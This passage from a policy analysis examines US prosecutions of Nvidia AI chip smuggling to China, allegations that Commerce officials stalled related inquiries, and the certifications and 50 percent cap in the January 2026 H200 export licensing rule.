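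On December 8, 2026, prosecutors announced a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one and adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao as a defendant (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Shao owns a Chinese electronics company that prosecutors connect to Megaspeed and the Chinese military. They allege that he financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China. The indictment appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026).

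DOJ has not charged Megaspeed, Super Micro or Nvidia. Megaspeed had said in November that its business was "legitimate and lawful". Super Micro blamed "three rogue individuals" and said it had blocked Megaspeed from its business since February 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Nvidia said it was cooperating with the government.

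On October 1, 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a small server reseller near Los Angeles. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes one alleged transaction, in which Lui ordered 27 restricted servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped to Kuala Lumpur, and a co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that they had gone to a buyer in China. As in the ALX case, the money did not come from a plausible end user. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months of 2024.

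In the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), an FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government". Prosecutors do not have to prove that to convict him, because none of the charges (conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money) depends on whether the buyer was a government or a private company.

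| Case | Alleged conduct | Charged | Value | Chips | Route or false destination | Charges | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | September 2023 to November 2025 | November 2025 | Nearly $4 million in wire transfers from China | A100s exported, H200s stopped (Faisal) | Malaysia, Thailand | Conspiracy to export illegally | Four people charged; outcome unclear |
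| Operation Gatekeeper | October 2024 to May 2025 for Hsu; from 2023 for the wider network | October to December 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempts | More than 7,000 H100s and H200s | US warehouses; papers named buyers in places such as Taiwan and Thailand | Smuggling and export control violations | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; two other men charged |
| Servers for Thai companies | May 2023 to at least April 2024 | March 2026 | $170 million order, never completed | Controlled chips in 600 of 750 servers | Thailand | Conspiracy to smuggle and to violate export controls | Three people charged; outcome unclear |
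| Super Micro servers | About October 2023 to December 2025 | March 2026; Shao added in December | $2.5 billion in purchases, at least $510 million of it diverted in spring 2025 | H200s and B200s (Faisal) | Taiwan, then elsewhere in Southeast Asia | Conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang and Shao are fugitives |
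| EarthMade | 2023 to 2024 | September 2026 | More than $300 million | Servers with Nvidia components | Malaysia, Singapore | Conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, money laundering conspiracy | Lui arrested October 1 |

The values measure different things, so adding them up makes little sense. Faisal's total of $974 million for four of the cases combines wire transfers in one, attempted exports in another and completed shipments in a third. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors describe a scheme to divert all $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the shipments for which they give both a date and an amount total $510 million, over about three weeks in April and May 2025.

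Few of the cases have ended. Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to the three original counts and to conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). EconoTimes dates the written plea agreement to November 12. The agreement requires Sun to testify if prosecutors ask, and his sentencing is set for September 2027. Liaw's next court date is in May 2027. Across five of the cases, EconoTimes counted one ruling that excluded key evidence, but it did not say which case the ruling damaged. The only prison sentence with a reported length is the year and a day that a California court imposed in June 2026, probably in the ALX case.

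### Penalties against companies

The largest corporate penalties of Trump's second term did not involve smuggled AI chips. Cadence agreed to plead guilty in July 2025 after exporting its chip-design software to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. The settlement included a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures. The violations took place between 2015 and 2020, according to the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026). They therefore began under Obama and ended in Trump's first term, and the investigation continued through Biden's whole term.

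The two BIS settlements of early 2026 concern equipment for making chips. In January, a European company agreed to pay $1.5 million because its Chinese subsidiary had transferred chipmaking items to a factory on the Entity List. In February, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for shipping equipment through a South Korean subsidiary to a Chinese company on the list. According to Alvarez & Marsal, this was the second-largest penalty, after Seagate's, that BIS had ever imposed outside a joint settlement with other agencies.

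These cases matter for AI because China needs design software and equipment to produce its own chips. But they are poor evidence of how hard the agencies pursue people who smuggle Nvidia chips. Such penalties fall on big companies that have offices and assets in the United States and good reason to settle, while smugglers often work through small firms that may have few assets to seize.

The Seagate penalty also casts doubt on the administration's claim that monetary penalties have increased eighteen-fold from the Biden years. Eighteen times Seagate's $300 million alone would be $5.4 billion. The Cadence, Applied Materials and European settlements total less than $400 million, including forfeitures, and smaller cases would not come close to making up the difference. The administration must have compared something other than total penalties under each president, perhaps a quiet year under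 Biden with a busy one under Trump. One or two large settlements can multiply such a figure even if the number of agents and investigations stays the same.

BIS wants even higher penalties. David Peters, who runs its enforcement arm, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that companies too often treat fines as "a mere cost of doing business". He asked Congress to more than triple the fixed maximum per violation, to match the $1.2 million that applies to arms exports. The increase would matter most for cheap goods, since the maximum for AI servers already depends on the value of the sale.

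No maker or major seller of AI chips or servers has yet paid a penalty in a chip smuggling case. In the March announcement, DOJ largely treated Super Micro as a company deceived by one of its executives. The company could still face a case, because the law can hold a company responsible for what its employees do on its behalf. Shareholders sued Super Micro within a week of the March indictment, alleging that it had concealed weaknesses in its compliance program. Nvidia told the US securities regulator in December that it would delay its quarterly report while it examined possible export control violations, according to The Straits Times.

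### What a count of cases can measure

The charges in all six AI chip investigations were filed in Trump's second term, but the alleged conduct in all six began under Biden. The EarthMade conduct ended before Trump returned to office, and nearly two years passed before the indictment. Counting cases by year of charge would therefore credit Trump's agencies with discovering schemes that Biden's may already have been investigating. Counting them by year of conduct would be no better, because smuggling that nobody noticed at the time is not evidence of good enforcement.

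The absence of chip prosecutions under Biden is much weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because charges typically come about two and a half years after the first alleged conduct. The gap was about a year for Hsu, a little over two years in the Janford and Super Micro cases, nearly three in the ALX and Thai cases, and roughly three for EarthMade. The chip controls began in October 2022, so with steady effort and typical delays, one would expect the first charges around spring 2025, a few months after Biden left office.

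The lack of a case under Biden is still some evidence that his administration did not treat chip smuggling as urgent from the start. His agencies had 27 months with the controls in force, and a more urgent effort might have produced at least one case in that time. The Hsu investigation reached a guilty plea within about a year of the first known offense, and prosecutors charged the Super Micro defendants ten months after the largest shipments they describe.

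Knowing when agents opened each investigation would help more than either tally, but officials have disclosed few of those dates. The Megaspeed inquiry began in 2024, under Biden. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in December 2026 that the investigation behind the new indictment had been running for "more than a year", so it could have begun under Biden or Trump.

Delay also limits what the 2026 cases can show about licensing. Prosecutors brought three of the six after BIS loosened its policy on H200 sales in January 2026, so the new policy did not stop prosecutions. But the conduct in all three started years earlier, and in at least two the investigation must have begun before the policy changed, because the charges came only two months later. These cases therefore can't show that licensing increased the pressure on smugglers.

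A rise in cases could also reflect more smuggling rather than more enforcement effort. If smugglers export twice as many chips and agents catch the same share, prosecutions double even though effort hasn't changed. Separating the two would require knowing what share of smuggling the agencies detect, and estimates of total smuggling vary too widely for that. The growing sums involved don't settle the question either, because AI servers cost far more than most smuggled electronics and the Super Micro case alone involves more money than all the others combined.

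Two law firms and a consultancy, all of which sell compliance advice, disagree about how to describe the trend. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) called the recent cases "an escalation", and Alvarez & Marsal wrote that enforcement had "shifted materially" in early 2026, while Morrison Foerster saw a consistent priority. "Escalation" is the better word for charges against individuals, because the number of defendants rose from apparently none to eighteen in sixteen months. Morrison Foerster could still be right about the effort behind those charges if much of the work started under Biden and only became visible later. The public record is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

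The record also leaves out every case that never reached court, such as those that ended in a warning letter. In March 2026, DOJ's National Security Division adopted a policy under which companies that report their own violations, cooperate fully and fix the problem can normally expect to avoid prosecution. If the policy works, companies will report more violations, and fewer violations will become criminal cases. The American count also excludes foreign prosecutions. In August 2026, for example, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China, according to EconoTimes.

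More cases from the Biden years will probably appear. The government generally has five years to bring charges under ECRA, which gives prosecutors until 2028 for conduct in 2023, and BIS has asked Congress to extend the limit to ten years. If the number of charges keeps rising, the increase may reflect old smuggling more than new enforcement effort. The count of prosecutions would also omit any investigation that a senior official stopped before it produced charges.

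## Whether Commerce held back its own investigators

In late 2026, current and former Commerce staff alleged that senior officials stalled dozens of inquiries into Nvidia chips before they could lead to charges. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick denies interfering. If the staff are right, Morrison Foerster's first claim is wrong about BIS, no matter how many cases DOJ has brought.

The dispute grew out of the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company that bought large numbers of Nvidia servers. In autumn 2026, the press reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed until August 2025. He has since admitted it. The affair led reporters and senators to ask whether Nvidia had used its access to officials to protect a customer, though the affair itself was not an export violation.

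### The Megaspeed inquiry from 2024 to 2026

The government says Commerce opened the inquiry in 2024 after detecting suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has given some support to that date. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reports that he told House investigators US authorities had asked late in 2024 for records related to Megaspeed, months before BIS's much broader request of May 2025. The inquiry therefore began under Biden, but in their joint statement of November 2026, the Department of Justice and Commerce credited it to the "excellent work" of Commerce under Lutnick, who took office in February 2025.

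That same month, Singapore's police and customs service began their own investigation of Megaspeed and several other companies, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so the police were investigating only whether the companies had lied in Singapore about where the servers were going. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether someone had then sent them elsewhere.

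On June 24, 2025, BIS agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed with Alice Huang present. The Singapore police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport. The ministry called the check "voluntary" and said Singapore first learned from it that the United States was interested in the company. The American departments called it an "enforcement action". The ministry's word is more accurate, since BIS has no power to search premises abroad. Neither government said in its statement what the agents found. If the servers were already in Malaysia or beyond, a visit to the company in Singapore was unlikely to establish where they were.

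DOJ then took the lead in the American investigation, while the Singapore police struggled to get evidence from abroad. They sought information about Super Micro but found the company's cooperation limited. They asked American officials for help at a meeting on July 7, 2025, and repeated the request to DOJ and the FBI several times from September. The ministry said that by November 2026 Singapore had still received only "limited information or assistance".

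In February 2026, the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed any offense over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly giving them inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed. They returned her passport on February 26, and she left Singapore that day and is barred from returning. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

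This outcome does not clear Megaspeed under American law, because Singapore was not applying American law. But the police of a friendly country held the passport of a central figure in the case for eight months, and DOJ announced no charge against her in that time or since. A request to extradite her might have failed, because countries usually extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both countries.

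*Why Didn't DOJ Assist Singapore's 2025 Criminal Investigation into Alice Huang?* (Swartz 2026) points out how little the Trump administration helped Singapore despite its repeated requests. DOJ may have had an innocent reason. It charged Super Micro's co-founder in March 2026 and was probably already investigating him in the autumn of 2025, when Singapore was asking about the company. Prosecutors rarely share evidence about suspects who may not know they are under investigation. This would explain DOJ's silence before the indictment better than its silence in the eight months afterward.

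The accounts also disagree on when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The American departments said that Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but Teter said the block came in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026). Nvidia may have taken a first step in June and a final one in October. If sales continued until October, the departments published a misleading date in a statement meant to correct inaccurate reports, and Megaspeed could have kept buying for more than three months after the check.

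BIS could have restricted sales to Megaspeed by every seller, not only Nvidia, by adding the company to the Entity List. It had not done so by mid-November 2026, almost 17 months after the check. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that the Treasury, State and War (formerly Defense) departments and the US Trade Representative had supported a listing for months, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026). BIS may have listed the company soon afterward, since *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reported on December 8 that lawmakers wanted to know why Commerce "took so long to blacklist" it.

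The delay is odd because Commerce does not decide alone. Under the EAR, a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury adds names to the list by majority vote. Three of the agencies Bessent named can sit on that committee, so together they could have outvoted Commerce. Perhaps the question never came to a vote, or the other agencies supported a listing less firmly than Bessent suggested. Commerce chairs the committee and BIS publishes its decisions, so either could also have delayed a listing.

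### What the staff alleged

The wider allegations come from CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, published on December 3, 2026. CBS cited four unnamed people familiar with BIS's enforcement arm, according to Raw Story's *'This stinks to high heavens'* (2026). They said that Lutnick, Kessler and other senior officials had interfered in inquiries during 2025. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes the CBS report as saying that dozens of inquiries into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt".

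*Lutnick Reportedly Blocked Nvidia Chip Smuggling Probes at Commerce* (Repocharts, 2026) quotes one source as saying that "50 or 60 investigations" involving Nvidia chips and third-party companies were "macheted down" after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives, including Teter and Jensen Huang. A former official said that "cases died inside Commerce". The sources said investigators grew so frustrated that they began taking leads to the FBI, some of which concerned billions of dollars' worth of chips.

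A spokesman for Lutnick called any allegation that he had interfered in cases "completely false". Nvidia did not respond to CBS.

The sources do not all describe the same thing. "Macheted down" suggests that someone deliberately cut the number of cases. Another Commerce official said that cases against some high-volume exporters "just went away, and nothing happened", which could just as well describe neglect. An agency also has to drop some leads because the evidence is weak, and an inquiry that has produced no charges may only be slow. Chip cases usually take long enough that an inquiry BIS opened in 2024 could still have been on a normal schedule at the end of 2025.

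Teter called Kessler in the summer of 2025 to ask whether BIS had played a role in Singapore's action against Alice Huang, according to a Bloomberg report that Raw Story relayed. In the weeks after the call, BIS staff had to send all requests about Nvidia through Kessler. Commerce has not disclosed who gave that instruction, according to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). In August, Teter emailed the agents working on the Megaspeed case that Kessler had given him permission to contact them, according to a New York Times report that Raw Story relayed.

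An instruction like this could slow a case without anyone closing it. Nvidia was an important source of evidence about Megaspeed, and BIS agents had asked for its sales records in May. If every further request needed Kessler's approval, he could hold up the inquiry by not answering. According to one source in CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, Kessler and Teter spoke several times a day. The article's sources also named Lutnick among the officials Teter spoke to that often.

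Frequent calls do not prove that the two men discussed investigations. Kessler is responsible for licensing as well as enforcement, and he had good reason to talk to Nvidia's lawyer because the company was seeking licenses for its H20 chip that same summer. An agency may want a single channel to a company during such talks. But that arrangement also let the official handling Nvidia's license requests decide whether agents could ask the company for evidence.

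The sources' anonymity makes their account hard to weigh. Current staff have good reason to withhold their names, since they could lose their jobs for speaking. Former staff may resent the people who ran the bureau, and outsiders cannot tell which case files each source saw. CBS, Bloomberg and The New York Times may have spoken to some of the same people, so their reports may not be independent. The call, the email and the instruction about Nvidia are easier to check than the general charge of interference, because each should have left a record.

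### A bureau already in difficulty

BIS performed poorly in 2025 even on work unrelated to smuggling. In August, Reuters reported that thousands of license applications were stalled. Its sources blamed turmoil at the bureau, including the departure of experienced staff and micromanagement by Kessler. Commerce defended the pace and said that BIS no longer rubber-stamped applications that raised serious security concerns.

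In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (November 2026), former officials similarly described "chaos" and "micromanaging" and alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling.

The Reuters report came out more than a year before the Megaspeed scandal, so its sources cannot have shaped their story to fit the scandal. That makes it more believable that work at BIS stalled. But the report also offers an explanation that doesn't involve protecting Nvidia, which is that an official who insists on approving everything will delay everything, including chip inquiries. Losing experienced people could have had the same effect, since a new agent needs time to learn a complicated case and the rules that applied to each shipment.

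Comparing Nvidia inquiries with others would help separate the two explanations. BIS concluded large cases against other companies in this period, including settlements with Cadence in July 2025 and Applied Materials in February 2026. Those settlements are only weak evidence that any stall was selective, because the investigations were years old and needed less new work than a fresh smuggling inquiry. The motive matters less than the effect for Morrison Foerster's claim, because an agency that lets smuggling cases lapse through disorder isn't treating them as a priority either.

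### Comparing the two accounts

The joint statement and the CBS report contradict each other less than the denials suggest. The departments mostly described what BIS did up to June 2025 and what DOJ did afterward, while the staff mostly described what happened inside BIS throughout 2025.

| Question | The departments' account | Other accounts | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did BIS pursue Megaspeed? | BIS opened an inquiry in 2024, requested records in May 2025 and made a check in June. | Officials discouraged inquiries into the company (Repocharts, on the CBS report). | Yes, if the discouragement came after June. |
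| Why did DOJ take over? | DOJ took the lead after the check. | Investigators took leads to the FBI because superiors blocked them (Raw Story, on the CBS report). | Yes, if the Megaspeed handover was routine and the other leads were not. |
| How many cases were there? | Prosecutors charged seventeen people in six investigations. | Managers cut back 50 or 60 investigations (Raw Story, on the CBS report). | Yes. The first figure covers only cases that reached charges. |
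| When did Nvidia stop selling to Megaspeed? | June 2025 | October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, on Teter's testimony) | Only if Nvidia acted in two steps. |
| Did Lutnick interfere? | His spokesman calls the allegation "completely false". | He and other officials interfered (Raw Story, on the CBS report). | No |

Every step the departments credited to BIS in the Megaspeed case dates from June 2025 or earlier. Teter's call to Kessler came after the Singapore check, and the instruction to send Nvidia requests through Kessler came after that. The joint statement therefore barely covers the disputed period. Its only claim about those months is that DOJ had the lead, which may be true but doesn't address BIS's other Nvidia inquiries.

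The figure of seventeen defendants does not fully rebut the staff's account. If agents did take cases to the FBI to get around their superiors, some of the prosecutions that the administration cites happened despite Commerce's leaders. A former law enforcement official told CBS that this was true of the Super Micro case, which "began as an export enforcement case", and that investigators do not normally bring in a partner "unless you are really stopped up".

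That last inference is weak. BIS agents routinely refer criminal cases to DOJ and work on them with the FBI. When DOJ announced the Super Micro charges in March 2026, it named BIS among the investigating agencies, so BIS agents had evidently stayed on the case. The FBI's involvement would suggest a problem only if those agents had approached the FBI without their managers' approval, or after their managers had refused to act.

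The stall cannot have been complete, either, because DOJ announced the ALX, Janford and Operation Gatekeeper cases between August and December 2025. The defendants in all three ran small firms or worked as middlemen, whereas CBS's sources complained about inquiries into high-volume exporters and foreign companies suspected of reselling chips. Officials could have let the small cases proceed while delaying the larger ones. The small cases may also have been easier to finish because much of the evidence was in the United States.

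### The December testimony

Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, the day CBS published its report. He had resigned from Nvidia on November 12 but had already returned as chief executive. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked in her opening statement "why our government let him" put profit ahead of national security, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

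Huang denied violating export controls, according to Repocharts, but he told the senators he believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to Bot Mutiny. But in May 2025, while Nvidia was lobbying against export restrictions, he had told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks quoted that remark in a letter to Commerce, which the Senate Banking Committee posted.

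By then, US authorities had already asked Nvidia for records on Megaspeed. Huang testified that he had read reports of smuggling by Megaspeed as early as May 2025, though it isn't clear whether he read them before or after he spoke to the reporters. His relationship with Alice Huang began in the second half of 2024 and lasted into early 2026, so it overlapped with much of the American inquiry. Nvidia has said Teter did not know about the relationship when he called Kessler.

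Nvidia's two witnesses disagree about when Huang learned of the sales block. Teter told House investigators under oath that he informed Huang "right away". "I told him that we should do it, and he accepted it," he said, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026). Huang had told the leaders of the same committees a day earlier that he learned of it "quite a bit later". The difference could matter in an enforcement case because the export rules count awareness of a high probability of diversion as knowledge. Investigators would want to know what Nvidia's executives knew about Megaspeed each time the company sold it more chips.

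DOJ has so far treated Nvidia as a witness rather than the focus of its smuggling cases, though it has served the company with subpoenas, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Huang testified that President Trump and Vice President JD Vance both urged him to return after he resigned, according to Repocharts. Their calls came too late to explain anything that happened at BIS in 2025, but BIS's leaders now know that the president personally wanted Huang back at a company whose sales they police. During the hearing, Trump criticized the senators' questioning but said, in Repocharts' paraphrase, that any investigation should be "strong but fair".

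Lutnick had not testified as of December 9, 2026. He agreed in November to appear before the committee on December 10 but then backed out. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, called the refusal "troubling and potentially telling" and threatened to compel him, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Scott also issued orders to preserve documents about Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro. The committee then arranged a sworn, transcribed interview for December 17, as Stanciuc reported in *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December* (2026).

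The criticism comes from both parties. Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said something had gone "badly wrong" inside Commerce, according to Mollman. A White House official told Newsweek that Trump had complete confidence in Lutnick. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January and could then demand case files as well as testimony. Kessler may have more useful evidence than Lutnick, since Kessler reportedly took Teter's calls and received the agents' requests.

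### DOJ's record and the conduct of BIS's leaders

A defender of the administration could point to the Singapore check. BIS sent agents to question the head of a large Nvidia customer five months after Trump took office, which would be strange if its leaders wanted to protect Nvidia. Handing a suspected crime to DOJ was also the right course. Once prosecutors had the lead, BIS's political appointees had good reason to stay out of the case, and a lack of visible activity at BIS would be normal.

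The defender could add that DOJ's investigation has produced results. In December 2026, prosecutors charged a Chinese businessman who allegedly financed servers for Megaspeed. Eighteen people have now been charged in chip cases, none of them under Biden. The critics rely on anonymous recollections, and no order to close a case has been published. Some of the 50 or 60 inquiries must have been weak, and managers who dropped them to focus on stronger ones would have been doing their jobs.

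This defense is fairly convincing for Megaspeed but less so for the other inquiries, because the departments have not explained what became of them. It also doesn't explain why Megaspeed was not put on the Entity List. A public listing can alert suspects to an investigation, but Megaspeed had known of the American interest since June 2025, when agents visited and questioned its chief executive. A listing would still have been useful after Nvidia and Super Micro stopped selling to the company, because other suppliers could still have sold to it.

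The delay over the listing is better evidence than any of the anonymous quotations, because Bessent spoke on the record about a fellow cabinet member's department. His account still needs checking, since cabinet members can be rivals, but it concerns the positions of several agencies, whose officials could contradict him if he were wrong.

On this evidence, "priority" describes DOJ in Trump's second term reasonably well. It has charged defendants ranging from small resellers to the co-founder of a major server maker, and it has sought evidence from Nvidia itself. The main evidence against that description is DOJ's limited help to Singapore. The word describes BIS's leaders poorly for the second half of 2025 and much of 2026, whether the cause was favoritism or bad management. BIS did tighten the chip rules in November 2026, but that doesn't show that it pursued people who had broken the earlier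 rules.

Case files could resolve much of the remaining dispute. Congressional investigators would need a list of the Nvidia inquiries open in January 2025, with the outcome of each and the reason for any closure. They would also need the requests that agents sent to Kessler, his answers and how long he took to respond. If he approved most of them within days, the staff's account would be much weaker. If he left requests unanswered for months while he spoke to Teter every day, the denial would be very hard to believe.

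Morrison Foerster's lawyers wrote in February 2026, before these allegations were public, and their work would not necessarily have revealed the problem. They see enforcement when a client receives a subpoena or a penalty notice, but a company may hear nothing when an inquiry into it stalls inside BIS.

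## What a license to sell AI chips to China requires

The agency accused of letting smuggling inquiries stall also licenses AI chip exports. Under the January 2026 rule, it reviews applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China case by case if the seller makes nine certifications about its chips, its American sales and its Chinese buyer, or commits to supply them before export. Otherwise, the old presumption of denial applies.

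### Which chips and buyers qualify

Under the rule, a chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits.

The MI325X, made by Nvidia's American competitor AMD, only just qualifies. BIS names it as a chip under the TPP ceiling of 21,000. The same week, Trump imposed a tariff on chips in two narrow performance bands, which the law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* links to the H200 and the MI325X. The higher band covers chips with a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 and memory bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200. If the MI325X is in that band, its TPP is between 20,800 and the 21,000 ceiling. BIS probably chose the ceiling so that this chip would qualify.

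The presumption of denial still applies to chips above the limits, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. For chips under the limits, the Bureau of Industry and Security eased its policy only for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. It still applies the presumption of denial to shipments from other countries and to transfers between users within China. A licensed buyer that wants to sell its H200s to another Chinese company would therefore need a new license and probably wouldn't get one.

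The presumption of denial also remains for Chinese companies' operations abroad. Tencent can get case-by-case review for H200s going to a data center in Shenzhen, but not for the same chips going to its data center in Malaysia, where American officials could inspect them more easily. The rule contains no explanation for the difference.

### The nine certifications

The exporter makes all nine certifications, but for several of them it has to rely on what the Chinese buyer says. BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" by any method it considers appropriate.

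| Certification | Who supplies the facts | Who could check them | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. US shipments so far, and the chip's specifications | Exporter | BIS, from sales records; the testing lab, for most specifications | Before export |
| 2. No harm to US supply | Exporter | BIS, from order books; US customers whose orders are late | Partly before export |
| 3. Exports within the 50 percent cap | Exporter | BIS, from sales records and export filings | Before export |
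| 4. No military or weapons use, and no barred parties | Exporter, relying on the buyer | BIS and other agencies, by screening names and using intelligence | Names before export; actual use only afterward, in China |
| 5. Customer screening | Chinese recipient, through the exporter | BIS, by reading the procedures; inspectors, by seeing them in use | Procedures before export; practice only afterward, in China |
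| 6. List of remote users | Chinese recipient, through the exporter | BIS, by screening names; inspectors, from usage records | Planned users before export; actual users only afterward, in China |
| 7. Limits on passing on trained models | Chinese recipient or its cloud customer | Inspectors with access to its systems; US intelligence | Only afterward, in China |
| 8. Physical security | Chinese recipient, through the exporter | Officials who visit the site | Description before export; the site only by a visit to China |
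| 9. Laboratory test | Independent US lab | BIS | Before export |

For the first certification, the exporter reports how many of the chips it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States. It also gives the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, peak power consumption and the speed of its connections to other chips. If any of these has changed since launch, the exporter must explain why, which makes it harder to sell China an improved chip under an old name.

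In the second certification, the supply test, the exporter makes two promises. The first is that it will not fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay any American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. Read literally, this promise means that a late delivery of Blackwell chips to Texas could block a shipment of H200s to Beijing. The second promise is that chips for China will not use factory capacity that would otherwise have produced similar or better chips for American users. This is very hard to check because it depends on what the factories would have made instead.

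Nvidia has said that it cannot meet all the demand for its chips. When it confirmed its first H200 license, its chief financial officer expected shortages of its advanced products to continue (Newsquawk, *NVIDIA (NVDA) confirms it was granted a US licence in February*). In August, Jensen Huang said that "unconstrained growth would be a lot higher" (Stan 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). Both statements are compatible with the certification if the shortage is in something other than chip factory capacity, such as memory, but they give BIS good reason to ask for evidence.

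The third certification is the cap, which needs some arithmetic and has its own section below.

Fourth, the exporter confirms that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No company on the Entity List may take part in the deal or use the chips remotely. The rule uses the EAR's definitions of military users and does not mention the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies, so a company on that list can still qualify.

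The fifth concerns how the buyer screens its own customers, to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely. BIS's introduction to the rule says the recipient "will employ rigorous" screening. But the binding text only requires the exporter to obtain a description of the screening procedures and send it to BIS, so a buyer could describe excellent procedures without following them.

For the sixth certification, the exporter lists the intended remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose parent companies are. BIS can screen these names before it decides. But a large cloud company signs up new customers all the time, and the certification includes no schedule for updating the list. BIS could add a schedule as a license condition.

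The seventh applies only if the recipient or end user rents out computing power. Such a company may not pass model weights trained on the chips to users who are not disclosed on the license, unless BIS authorizes it. It also may not give barred parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips, even indirectly. Taken literally, the first limit would forbid the company to publish a model's weights for anyone to download, as several Chinese developers do. These limits are probably the hardest to enforce, because weights are files that a company can copy without moving any chips, and an inspection of the chips would not show who has the models.

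The eighth requires only a description of the site's physical security. American officials would need the buyer's consent, and normally Beijing's cooperation, to see the site themselves.

The ninth requirement, the strictest, is that an independent laboratory test every shipment in the United States, though it may test a sample that it chooses itself. The lab must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in any party to the sale, and it may earn nothing from the export except its fee. It confirms that the chips' processing power, memory and connections do not exceed what the exporter declared. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) describes the test as verifying "performance and security", but the rule specifies only performance measures. The test would detect a stronger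 chip that an exporter passed off as an H200, but most of the smuggling cases that DOJ has charged are about where chips went, which a lab cannot test.

BIS can check the cap, the sales figures and the laboratory test before export, using records held by American companies that have a lot to lose by lying. But these conditions mainly protect American supply and confirm what the chip is. The conditions meant to keep the chips' computing power from the Chinese military depend largely on the buyer's word, and for these the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) is right to call the licensing requirements "difficult to audit and enforce". Several policy researchers dismissed all the safeguards as soon as BIS published them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) called them "almost entirely unenforceable", and McGuire's *The New AI Chip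 Export Policy to China* called the policy itself "unenforceable". These judgments are too harsh on the three conditions BIS can check before export, though how much it could check in practice also depends on its staff.

### How the 50 percent cap works

The cap limits exports of a chip to China and Macau to half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. BIS measures both sides in total TPP, but every unit of a given model has the same TPP, so for a single model one can simply count chips:

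chips exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × chips shipped to US customers

By May 2026, BIS had approved exports of 879,868 chips. If they were all the same product, the exporter would have to have shipped at least

879,868 ÷ 0.5 = 1,759,736

of them to American customers, or about 1.76 million.

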